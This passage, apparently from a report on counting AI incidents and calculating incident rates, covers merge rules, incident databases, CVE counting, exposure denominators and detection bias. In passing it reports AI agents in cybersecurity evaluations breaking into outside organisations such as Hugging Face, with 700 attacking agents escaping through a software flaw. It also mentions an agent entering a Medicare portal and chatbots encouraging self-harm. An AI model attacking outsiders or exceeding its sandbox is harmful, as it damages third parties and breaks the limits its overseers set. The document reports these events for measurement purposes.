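The row for causes gives ranges because a cause can be traced back to different points. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI says that the behaviour behind the breach emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier, and calls it a failure of alignment as much as of security. If that behaviour is the cause, all three events belong to one long incident. If the cause is the software flaw, the outage and the attack are separate, because the agents escaped through a different vulnerability in Artifactory. A broad enough cause, such as "models attack outsiders during cybersecurity tests",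 would even merge OpenAI's case with Anthropic's and AISI's. But OpenAI said that the incidents involving AISI and Irregular, a security testing company, were separate, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

If events are merged only when they involve the same model version, the Hugging Face attack counts as several incidents, even though the agents worked together. Underhill (2026) reports in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* that several OpenAI models took part and that an internal research model, IM1, drove most of the activity. The rule also penalises developers that release new versions often. A fault that causes trouble in five successive versions counts five times, but it would count once if the developer had kept a single version in service.

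Victims are easier for outsiders to identify, but someone has to decide who counts as one. Including the early-July outage makes OpenAI a victim, because its own systems failed. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* mentions that OpenAI reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. If each account had a different owner and every owner counted, the attack alone would have up to five victims.

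A time window looks more mechanical, but it needs a length and a starting point. Suppose that events happen at times t₁, t₂, … and that two neighbouring events belong together if they are no more than g days apart. The number of incidents is then

N = 1 + (number of gaps longer than g).

If g is four days, a fault that recurs every three days counts as a single incident that never ends, while one that recurs every five days counts as a new incident each time. Counting by fixed one-day blocks would divide a continuous six-day attack into at least six incidents.

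The developer may also choose the dates. According to Fortune, OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes this as the period OpenAI defined as in scope. But a version of the same findings under the same title from Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety organisation that took part, gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July, which would include the outage.

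Counting by the developer's decisions suits a regulator who wants to know how often a company made a bad choice. OpenAI ran the models with reduced safeguards, and if one decision covered the whole evaluation, the 700 attacking agents count as one mistake. Anthropic's three breaches could come from one faulty test template or from three unrelated mistakes. Only internal records can show how many decisions were involved, so outsiders can't apply this rule unless the developer publishes those records.

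### How the public databases decide

The AI Incident Database separates incidents from the reports about them. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 750 incidents and over 3,000 supporting reports, or about four reports per incident. When human editors match a new article to a known incident, the number of reports rises but the number of incidents stays the same.

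The editors proposed a further category, the "variant", for repeated failures. An event is a variant of a known incident if it has the same causes, produces similar harm and involves the same AI system. If a translation tool makes the same sexist error for thousands of users, that could count as one incident with thousands of variants. The 700 agents would probably fall under one incident by this test because they attacked the same organisation for the same purpose, but several models were involved, which makes the match less clear. Anthropic's breaches involved three models, so an editor who treats each model as a separate system would record three incidents.

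Editors cannot always apply the test, because it depends on technical details that news reports rarely contain. Paeth and colleagues give the example of self-driving car crashes, which may have different causes. Some investigations report these crashes as a group, without details that distinguish them, so the editors have to record the group.

Other events lack clear boundaries in time. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the faulty components entered the process, and the harm continued after the accusations, with many children placed in foster care. Counting the scandal as one incident hides how many families it harmed, but counting each family would treat harms with a common cause as unrelated. Disinformation campaigns pose a similar problem. The database has a separate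 incident for a deepfake aimed at Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, but single entries for whole Russian campaigns that contain many such events.

The OECD's monitor takes clusters of news articles from a commercial news platform and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated material. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window. Articles about the same event that appear more than four days apart may become separate incidents.

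A four-day rule is likely to split one event into several incidents often, because journalists return to an event when a lawsuit begins or an investigation ends. In the case of the Hugging Face attack, Fortune covered the company's account on 29 July, OpenAI gave a presentation on 5 August, and the full reports came out on 26 August. If coverage had appeared only on those dates, the gaps would be 7 and 21 days, and the rule would count one attack as three incidents. Articles published in between might have shortened the gaps enough to prevent this, so an event with sparse coverage could generate more records than one that stayed in the news.

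When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. The gap comes partly from differences in sources and definitions, and partly from duplicates and "composite narratives", the researchers' term for articles about a pattern or a general danger rather than one event.

### What happened when researchers removed the duplicates

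Mengesha and colleagues examined how much this matters for one kind of harm. They wanted to count conversations in which a US user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them. They searched both databases for 2024 and 2025, then inspected the matches.

| What adds one to the count | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
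| OECD monitor: a matching record | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| OECD monitor: an individual case | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| OECD monitor: a harm within those cases | 1 | 4 | 4 times |
| AI Incident Database: a matching record | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AI Incident Database: an estimated harm | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | About 5,000 to 55,000 times |

Most of the OECD matches were repeated accounts of the same deaths, reports of the resulting lawsuits, or composite narratives. After the researchers removed duplicates and composites, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The number of records grew 9.6-fold because the number of cases tripled and the number of records per case rose by a factor of 3.2, from 8 to about 26. If the number of records per case had stayed constant, records would have grown at the same rate as cases. It probably rose because the subject attracted more attention.

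In the AI Incident Database, a single record could represent one death or tens of thousands of conversations. The 12 matches for 2025 were six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three composites. Almost all the estimated harm came from two of the composites: a statement by OpenAI on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and an assessment of chatbot characters designed to promote harm. The three safety tests also counted as matches, although the user in each was a tester.

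None of these rows is a good estimate of how often the harm occurred. The OECD's monitor recorded only a few individual cases, while the researchers' estimate from usage data is millions of conversations a year. They argue that a database that counts some incidents twice still gives a reasonable lower bound, because so many harms go unreported. That is plausible for private conversations, but less so for rare, heavily reported events such as the breach of a well-known company, where duplicates could outnumber unreported incidents.

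The small numbers limit what this case study can show. With one case in 2024, counting one missed death from that year would reduce the growth from 3 times to 1.5 times. The main finding, that 77 records can contain three individual cases, does not depend on the trend.

### How cybersecurity numbers its flaws

Software security has the most developed rules for deciding whether two problems count as one. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program is an international, voluntary scheme that gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability its own identifier. Authorised organisations, many of them software suppliers, assign the identifiers. The latest rulebook, *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026, version 4.2.0), took effect on 25 August.

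The scheme counts flaws rather than attacks. A vulnerability keeps one identifier even if criminals exploit it a million times, so the rules are a model for counting causes but cannot be used to count victims or events.

Their central test is whether a flaw is "independently fixable". MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules*, published by the organisation that runs the catalogue and last updated in 2018, explains that two bugs pass if a supplier could write a code fix for one that leaves the other alone. It doesn't matter whether the supplier actually fixes them separately. The current rules apply the test as follows:

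| Situation | Identifiers |
|---|---|
| A supplier could fix two flaws separately | 2 |
| It is unclear whether a supplier could fix them separately | 1 |
| One condition occurs only when the other does | 1 |
| Several products share the vulnerable code | 1 for all of them |
| Several products have the same flaw in different code | 1 per product |
| It is unclear whether the products share the code | 1 per product |
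| An incomplete fix leaves some insecurity | The existing identifier or a new one |

The third row covers a chain of faults. If a program writes past the end of its memory only when an earlier calculation overflows, the two errors count as one vulnerability. The rules also set defaults for most doubtful cases. They assign one identifier when there is uncertainty about fixes and several when there is uncertainty about shared code. For counts to be comparable, everyone needs to use the same defaults.

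An older version of the CVE scheme merged flaws by type and treated everything that one person disclosed within 48 hours as a single disclosure, so five similar flaws in the same version of a product could receive one identifier. HSSEDI's *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), written by a research institute for the US Department of Homeland Security, proposed counting flaws separately if they were "independently fixable". Specialists disagreed on whether to define a type by its cause, its impact or the method of attack, and establishing the type took a lot of research. The institute expected the change to cut processing time by about 10%. The change would also affect the totals, because five similar flaws that a supplier could fix separately would now receive five identifiers.

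Even this rule leaves room for disagreement. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* (2024), a commentary from a company that sells code-scanning tools, calls the definition of "independently fixable" too vague to use. It compares two flaws in HTTP/2, a protocol that web servers use. Both affected many products, and no single fix cured either, but Rapid Reset received one identifier for the protocol while CONTINUATION Flood received dozens for individual products. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which assigns identifiers for one family of software, takes the phrase to mean that a change to the affected product can fix the problem. That is a different test from whether a supplier can fix one flaw without touching another.

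The CVE Program lets anyone dispute a record, and disputed records carry a visible tag and an explanation. An assigning organisation can split one identifier into several or merge several into one, but if it merges them it must reject the redundant ones and explain why. Synack's *The problems with vulnerability reporting* recounts how an anonymous person obtained an identifier, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, for a fault in curl, a widely used download tool. Curl's maintainer said the fault was an ordinary bug that he had fixed years earlier. Anyone counting records can use the dispute tags to leave out such cases, which the raw total includes.

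Changes to the CVE rules do not apply to existing identifiers. Old references therefore stay valid, but a long series mixes records made under different rules. That is tolerable in a catalogue meant mainly to let people refer to the same flaw. AI incident counts are often used to measure trends, so when a rule changes, their keepers would do better to leave published records unchanged and separately recount a year or two of old events under the new rule. Readers could then see how much of a rise came from the rule change. Records can still be corrected when new facts emerge, as the CVE rules allow. The discovery that 700 agents had taken part in the Hugging Face attack would be a reason to amend its record, whatever rule was in force.

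### Does "independently fixable" work for model behaviour?

The test works well for the ordinary software around a model. OpenAI could fix the vulnerability in Artifactory without retraining any model, and retraining would not fix it. By this test, the Hugging Face breach exposed at least two flaws, one in the software and one in the agents' behaviour. Although the attack needed both, the rule on interdependent conditions does not merge them, because the vulnerability in Artifactory would exist whether or not any agent tried to cheat.

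Separating one behaviour of a model from another is harder than separating faults in code. A programmer who corrects a line of code can usually say which fault it removes, but retraining adjusts weights that many behaviours share, so reducing one kind of misconduct may change another. The number of flaws also depends on what "fixable" means. If it means fixable by retraining, much of what a model does wrong might count as one flaw. If filtering the model's output also counts as a fix, almost any behaviour that the filter can recognise becomes a separate flaw.

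Fixes to behaviour are also often partial. Mengesha and colleagues used figures that OpenAI published on its own models to estimate the share of undesired replies in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. They put it at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September after a new model came out, and 8% from October after an update. The CVE rules let the assigning organisation decide whether what remains after an incomplete fix is a new vulnerability, so the same history could count as one, two or three flaws.

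A threshold would make the decision less arbitrary. Suppose that a behaviour occurs at rate p before a change to the model and p′ after it. The relative reduction is

r = (p − p′)/p.

A drop from 60% to 20% is a 67% reduction, and a drop from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction. If a fix requires a reduction of at least 80%, only the two changes together count as a fix. If it requires 90%, the flaw remains open even after both changes. To show that two behaviours can be fixed independently, a developer would also have to show that fixing one left the rate of the other roughly the same, in a test that the model could not recognise as a test. That last condition is hard to meet, as AISI's researchers found with Mythos 5.1.

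The CVE rules count two flaws as one when it is unclear whether they can be fixed independently. This default is reasonable if most cases are clear, but doubt is common with model behaviour, and the same rule would let a developer count many different failures as one on the grounds that it did not understand them. It would be safer to count doubtful cases separately and merge them once someone has shown a common cause.

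The rule on shared code applies better to AI. If ten products use the same model and show the same failure, the developer can record one flaw with ten affected products. Similar failures in models from two developers would count separately. The rule is harder to apply to models with a common ancestor, such as successive versions or copies that customers have trained further, because outsiders may not know how much the weights still have in common.

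The CVE rules advise against assigning identifiers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. An AI incident count with the same exclusion would probably leave out IM1, the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, even though an unreleased model can still break into another company. AI counts can borrow the CVE approach to disputes and shared code, but they would have to drop this exclusion.

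MITRE's *CVE Abstraction Content Decisions*, an archived guide to splitting and merging CVE entries, says that applying such rules properly depends mainly on the quality of the available information. Such rules are harder to apply to AI incidents because outsiders can rarely inspect the model, and even its developer may not know why it acted as it did.

### Several systems, or many small events

All of these rules are hard to apply when no single system or event is responsible. In January 2026, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz argued in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the European Commission's draft guidelines on reporting serious incidents under the AI Act assumed one system, one occurrence and a simple link from cause to harm. One of their examples is the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without any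 explicit agreement.

If four companies' algorithms push up prices together, that is one incident when counting market events, four when counting systems, and none when counting malfunctions, because each algorithm may have worked as its owner intended. A regulator could more easily treat the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face as copies of one system, since all of them belonged to one developer and most ran on one model. That approach doesn't help in counting incidents that involve algorithms from companies that do not share data.

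Fernández Ashman and colleagues also point to the espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool. The attackers split their work into small tasks that each looked innocent. No single task would clearly have been reportable under the draft, yet together they amounted to a major attack. Merging events usually lowers the count, but here it would raise it from zero to one.

When a definition includes a severity threshold, the counting rule has to state whether to merge linked events before or after applying it, because a company could comply with the threshold either way and report a different number. If one fault causes 12 losses of €10,000 each and the threshold is €100,000, a company that applies the threshold first finds no reportable incident, because each loss is too small. If it merges the losses first, it has one incident worth €120,000.

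The objection concerned the draft, but part of the problem lies in the wording of the Act itself. The word "indirectly" in its definition of a serious incident leaves room for a chain of events that passes through other systems. However, the definition still refers to "an AI system", in the singular, and does not mention harm that accumulates over several occurrences. Guidelines can interpret that phrase generously, but they cannot rewrite it. The OECD's definition covers both cases, since it refers to a "series of events" and to "one or more AI systems". This establishes that a series of events can be an incident, but not when the series ends or whether four companies in one market should file one report or four.

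## What should an incident count be divided by?

An incident rate divides the number of incidents, I, by the exposure, E, so that a developer does not look worse merely because its agents do more work:

rate = I/E.

Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that reported harms may double because systems are failing more often, because reporting or detection has improved, or because deployment has doubled. Exposure figures can show whether deployment explains the rise, but they cannot distinguish among the other explanations.

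The incidents and the exposure have to come from the same activity. The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal was apparently in training or testing, so dividing that incident by the number of customers' ChatGPT conversations would give a meaningless rate.

### What each exposure leaves out

Developers could divide their incident counts by at least seven quantities. The tokens in the table are the short pieces of text a model reads and writes.

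| Exposure | Where it fits | What a rate per unit can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Users | How widespread a harm is among people | Heavy users have far more opportunities for harm than light users |
| Conversations | Harmful replies from chatbots | A conversation may be one question or thousands of messages |
| Tasks | Agents that do similar work | Tasks differ in length and difficulty, and splitting one job into ten tasks cuts the rate to a tenth |
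| Agent-hours | Agents that work for long periods unsupervised | An agent that works twice as fast has twice the rate per hour for the same conduct |
| Tool calls | Actions that affect other systems | Reading a file and deleting a database each count as one call |
| Tokens | Any model, since developers already count tokens for billing | A model that reasons at greater length has a lower rate without being safer |
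| Affected decisions | Hiring, lending and medicine | Decisions differ in what is at stake, and many organisations do not record when AI influenced one |

A good measure of exposure rises when the opportunities for harm rise and otherwise stays the same. Tokens are a poor measure for most incidents involving agents, because a longer chain of reasoning uses more tokens without giving the agent access to anything new. Agent-hours are better, but they include time an agent spends in a sealed environment. For attacks on outside organisations, a narrower unit such as agent-hours with live internet access would reflect the opportunities for harm more closely.

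Some exposures are easy to define, but the data is unavailable. According to a Harvard Business School report cited by Santoro, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants. Calculating a rate of discrimination, however, requires the number of individual hiring decisions that AI shapes. Nobody knows that number, because employers do not have to disclose these decisions and vendors do not report volumes. For deepfakes, even the unit is in dispute. It could be the number of synthetic files, the number of people who see them, or the number of settings in which they could do harm, such as an election.

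### Two developers, two rankings

In this invented example, developer A has more incidents and more agent-hours, but developer B completes more tasks. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 12 | 5 | A |
| Agent-hours | 300,000 | 50,000 | |
| Tasks | 1 million | 2 million | |
| Incidents per 100,000 agent-hours | 4.0 (2.1 to 7.0) | 10.0 (3.2 to 23.3) | B |
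| Incidents per million tasks | 12.0 (6.2 to 21.0) | 2.5 (0.8 to 5.8) | A |

The intervals are exact Poisson intervals, the standard choice for counts of rare events. For x incidents in exposure E, the limits are

lower = χ²(0.025; 2x)/2E and upper = χ²(0.975; 2x + 2)/2E,

where χ²(p; k) is the value below which a share p of the chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom lies. Any spreadsheet can calculate it. At the lower limit, the chance of x or more incidents is only 2.5%, and at the upper limit the chance of x or fewer is only 2.5%.

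Per hour, B's observed rate is 2.5 times A's, but the two intervals overlap from 3.2 to 7.0. Overlapping intervals do not prove that two rates are equal, so it is better to test the difference directly. B has one seventh of the total hours, so if the true hourly rates were equal, it would have one seventh of the 17 incidents on average, and five or more about 8% of the time. The data therefore suggest, but do not establish, that B is worse per hour. The evidence that B is better per task is much stronger. If the rates per task were equal, B would have five or fewer of the 17 incidents only about 0.2% of the time.

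The two rankings conflict because the developers' tasks differ in length:

incidents per task = incidents per hour × hours per task.

A has a lower rate per hour, but its tasks take 18 minutes on average, 12 times as long as B's 1.5 minutes. A security team that watches running agents would want the hourly rate. A customer choosing between them for a job would want the rate per task for jobs of that kind, which these totals don't provide. If both developers published incidents, hours and tasks for each broad type of work, readers could calculate whichever rate they needed, and neither developer could report only the rate that made it look better.

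The intervals also assume that incidents occur independently and at a constant rate. If one fault caused three of B's five incidents and the counting rule merges events with a common cause, B's count falls to three and its rate to 6.0 per 100,000 hours, with an interval of 1.2 to 17.5. The interval does not account for uncertainty about the merging rule, which can matter as much as chance.

A third developer, C, might report no incidents, but this is strong evidence of safety only if C's exposure is large. The earlier calculation for a year without serious incidents also works with exposure, E, in place of years: the highest compatible rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/E. If C's agents have worked for 10,000 hours, that is 30 per 100,000 hours, three times B's observed rate. C would need 75,000 hours without an incident to rule out A's observed rate of 4 per 100,000 hours.

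### Estimating exposure when nobody reports it

Most developers publish no exposure figures, so outsiders have to estimate them. Mengesha and colleagues, whose duplicate count the previous section described, propose a method called SORT. It starts with a question in a fixed form, "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", with four parts:

- The subject is whoever or whatever is at risk, such as people, systems or conversations.
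- The opportunity is what exposes the subject to harm.
- The risk event is the harm that adds one to the count.
- The timeframe is the period.

The analyst then estimates the total harm H and the exposure E in two successive periods. The evidence for each estimate falls into one of four tiers. In tier 1, an authoritative source such as a crash register provides the number directly. In tier 2, the analyst combines several partial sources, and incident databases provide a minimum for harm. In tier 3, experts suggest a plausible range. In tier 4, the analyst abstains because the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100. The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the estimates for H and E.

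The change in harm per exposure is

(H₂/H₁)/(E₂/E₁),

and its direction, together with the direction of exposure, gives one of four trend classes:

| | Harm per exposure rises | Harm per exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falls** | Concentrating | Receding |

A case is "unclassifiable" if either trend stays within about 5% of no change or the evidence is too weak. The classes describe direction but not scale, so total harm can keep growing in a case labelled "Mitigating".

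The method works poorly for deliberate harm, because attackers do not disclose their attempts and failed attacks often go unrecorded. The researchers tried it on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms. In their main source, recorded breaches at such firms fell from 117 in one year to 50 in a later one, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They attribute the fall to noise and changes in who contributed data, and label the case unclassifiable. They gave the same label to deepfake investment scams and wrongful arrests after facial recognition.

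### The chatbot case

The researchers got a clearer result for the conversations about suicide and self-harm that they had searched for in the databases. In SORT's terms, the subject is conversations between US users and chatbots, the opportunity is a user seeking support, and the risk event is a harmful reply.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure: conversations in which a user seeks such support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
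| Harm: those in which the chatbot responds badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The paper gives the last figure as about 0.55, although it prints the fraction upside down, as 3/1.7. The number of harmful conversations increased, but the chance that any one conversation was harmful fell by almost half, so the case counts as "Mitigating".

No source reports either total, so both are tier 2 estimates. The researchers took the number of people worldwide who use ChatGPT each week, counted 18% of them as American, and scaled up by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to include rival chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. To estimate exposure, they multiplied these numbers by the share of weekly ChatGPT users who, according to OpenAI, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning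 or intent, which is around 0.15%. To estimate harm, they then multiplied by their estimates of the share of undesired replies from OpenAI's models, which fell from 60% to 8% during 2025 (see the previous section).

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The 0.15% figure, published in October 2025, also holds for 2024 and for every other company's chatbot.
- Other chatbots respond badly as often as ChatGPT and improved at the same time.
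- Each affected user has one such conversation a week.
- People use the default model.

The user numbers have a limited effect on the trend because both H and E contain the number of users and the 0.15%, which largely cancel when one is divided by the other. This leaves the average share of undesired replies, weighted towards the months with more users. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore extends OpenAI's own test result to the whole market. OpenAI measured those shares on conversations it called "challenging", so 60% may be too high for ordinary conversations, which would make the estimate of millions of harmful conversations too high as well.

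Using one company's figures to represent the whole market became riskier over time, because OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60%. As a rough check, suppose ChatGPT had 65% of the 2025 conversations and the rate for all other chatbots stayed at 60%. The overall rate for 2025 would be 0.65 × 33% + 0.35 × 60%, or about 43%. Harm per exposure would still have fallen, but only to 0.71 of its earlier level, and there would be about 5.1 million harmful conversations instead of 4 million. An average could also hide a worse trend among teenagers, who feature in most of the high-profile deaths and are drawn to chatbots that play characters. The researchers suggest analysing teenagers and those platforms separately.

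The paper's confidence weights are 58.6% for "Mitigating", 31.6% for "Unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "Escalating". They come from a simulation in which each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. These factors are rough judgements. Under the paper's formulas, harm per exposure falls in roughly 82% of the simulated cases and rises in about 14%. The method divides only the difference between these two figures, about 68%, among the trend classes and assigns the rest to "Unclassifiable", so the 58.6% is not the probability that harm per conversation fell.

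The simulation draws harm and exposure independently, but an error in the number of users would shift both in the same direction and mostly cancel in the ratio. The simulation therefore overstates the uncertainty due to user numbers. The larger uncertainty is whether OpenAI's test results describe other companies' products, and the simulation accounts for this only with a factor of two that the analysts chose.

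### Crashes per mile

Automated driving has the most established exposure unit of any AI application, which is miles driven. The official data do not yet support Santoro's claim that this is the one field where the denominator problem largely does not exist because regulators can calculate crashes per million miles and compare companies.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires named companies to report crashes on public roads in which the automation was on at any point from 30 seconds before impact. The rules differ between automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and "Level 2" assistance, which needs an attentive human driver. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the current thresholds:

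| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a strike on a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report for this alone |
| Other property damage | Monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated vehicle struck something | No report |

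To estimate paperwork, NHTSA forecasts about 5,425 initial reports a year on automated driving systems and 3,704 on Level 2 systems. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies reported 927 crashes of autonomous vehicles in the 12 months before June 2026. Since 2021, they had reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths.

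Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far these travel. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* therefore warns that the counts are not adjusted for any measure of exposure, and urges caution in comparing companies. Several organisations asked for changes to the rules in 2026, but NHTSA declined to add mileage. It described the scheme as an early warning of defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparison, and said it could request mileage during an investigation. Before the 2025 changes to the reporting rules, NHTSA was considering a permanent rule that could require fleet numbers and miles travelled, according to *NHTSA To Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, a note by the law firm Honigman. In May 2026 the agency was still planning a permanent rule.

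Without official mileage, even a national crash rate is an estimate. Mengesha and colleagues applied SORT to automated vehicles and found 537 reported crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the estimated rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. Their simulation gave "Mitigating" a weight of 91%.

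The crash counts are tier 1 evidence, but the mileage is weaker. To estimate total automated mileage for 2025, the researchers divided the distance driven by Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, by its share of all automated driving. For that share they averaged two figures, Waymo's 49% of miles and its 68% of crash reports. Its share of crash reports equals its share of miles only if Waymo crashes as often per mile as other automated vehicles. Using 49% alone gives about 4.4 crashes per million miles in 2025, and 68% gives about 7.5. Both are below 9.4, so the direction of the result is the same with either figure.

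Part of the apparent fall may also come from a change in the rules. NHTSA designed the $1,000 threshold, which took effect on 16 June 2025, to filter out many crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated one. Some types of crash that counted in 2024 therefore no longer counted in the second half of 2025.

### California's disengagement reports

For years California collected data on both miles driven and events, but the event data were unsuitable for comparing companies. From 2014 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies with testing permits to report each "disengagement", in which a safety driver took over because the technology failed or safety required it. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) records that test vehicles covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. Dividing disengagements by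 miles gives a rate, but the DMV warned that the disengagement reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

Disengagements are hard to compare between companies because they depend on human judgement. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble will report more disengagements than one that tells its drivers to wait, even if the software is identical. Companies also test on different roads. The reports also left out all driving under commercial deployment permits, and with it much of the mature technology. Waymo, which has such a permit, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's paper.

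California's DMV adopted regulations on 28 April 2026 that abolish disengagement reports. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026) says that some provisions apply immediately and others will follow over the coming months. Companies will report system failures, vehicles stuck in traffic lanes, and total miles, for both testing and deployment. They must also report hard braking by test vehicles on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The rules define hard braking as a loss of at least 3 metres per second of speed, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Sensor data can be used to identify hard braking in the same way for every vehicle, whatever a company tells its drivers. Crash reports will follow the federal format whichever permit a company holds, so California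 should be able to calculate crash rates from figures that companies must report.

### Why miles alone are not enough

The opportunity for harm in a mile of driving can vary from place to place. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers in four cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human drivers', on a small sample. The overall figure therefore depends on how Waymo divides its miles among the cities.

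Suppose two companies drive equally well, with 2 crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 5 in San Francisco. X drives 80% of its miles in Phoenix and has an overall rate of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6. Y drives 80% of its miles in San Francisco and has a rate of 4.4. Y looks 69% worse because of where it drives. Statisticians correct for this by applying the same weights to both companies:

standardised rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …,

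where r is a company's rate in each city and w is that city's share of an agreed mix. With equal weights, both companies score 3.5. The calculation requires crashes and miles for each city, and a statewide total for miles is not enough. Agent-hours need the same treatment, since an hour spent summarising documents and an hour spent probing a network offer very different opportunities for harm.

The crashes counted in the numerator also have to be comparable. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that the IIHS researchers discarded roughly a quarter of the reported robotaxi crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or would not have been reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* adds that driverless cars carry expensive sensors, so a minor bump is more likely to exceed a dollar threshold for damage than the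 same bump to an ordinary car. Waymo calculates that 41% of its federally reported collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour, and says it can't reliably estimate how often human drivers have such contacts. Differences in how companies learn of crashes also affect the counts, as the next section explains.

The choice of human baseline can change a verdict just as much. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. By Tesla's own figure, the average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, which makes the robotaxis about four times worse. An estimate attributed to NHTSA, one crash every 500,000 miles, makes them more than eight times worse. Chance does not explain the gap with either baseline, because the Poisson interval for 14 crashes runs from one every 34,000 miles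 to one every 105,000. A difference in what counts as a crash might explain some of it. If 41% of Tesla's crashes were as slight as Waymo's slightest, removing them would leave about eight, or one every 100,000 miles. That is still more than twice the rate in Tesla's baseline, though nobody has shown that the baseline leaves out the same kind of contact.

### Three exposures for one hospital

In healthcare there is no equivalent of the mile. Santoro notes that hospitals already track adverse events, but that no major regulator has set out how to turn them into rates for AI. He offers three candidate exposures:

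- **Model inference.** Each output counts, such as a risk score or a warning, whether or not a clinician sees it. This captures all of the model's activity, but one hospital stay can produce hundreds of outputs, and current records cannot trace an injury back to one of them.
- An **AI-assisted clinical decision** is one in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. It is closest to the point where AI affects care. Most electronic health records do not mark such decisions, although better logging could fix that.
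- The **patient encounter** counts if an AI system is active in any capacity. Hospitals can estimate this most easily from existing data, but an encounter in which AI sorted the paperwork counts the same as one in which it drove the diagnosis.

Suppose a hospital records six adverse outcomes in a year with 3 million model outputs, 60,000 assisted decisions and 12,000 encounters. Its rate is 2 per million outputs, 1 per 10,000 decisions or 5 per 10,000 encounters. If it then installs a tool that produces another 3 million background scores nobody reads, the rate per output halves even though patients are no safer.

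Santoro argues that each choice of unit also implies a view of who is responsible. A rate per output directs attention to the model and its developer, a rate per decision to how clinicians use the model's advice, and a rate per encounter to the hospital that installed it. Whichever unit regulators choose, he wants exposure broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because a good average can hide a group of patients who fare much worse.

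Showing that AI caused the harm requires comparing these patients with similar patients whose clinicians worked without AI, much as IIHS compared robotaxis with human drivers in the same cities. Even a well-measured rate per decision would not be enough, because some of these patients would have had bad outcomes anyway.

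## How do detection and disclosure distort the counts?

A developer's published count includes an incident only if somebody notices it and the developer then decides to publish it. The count C is therefore a product of four factors:

C = E × r × m × q.

Here E is exposure, r is the true number of incidents per unit of exposure, m is the probability that the developer detects an incident, and q is the probability that it publishes an incident it has detected. The share d in the earlier example of two developers was m × q. Separating m and q helps because they have different causes. Better monitoring raises m, while q depends on company policy and the law.

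### A safer developer with more incidents

In this invented example, developer A's agents cause a third as many incidents as developer B's, but A monitors and publishes more.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
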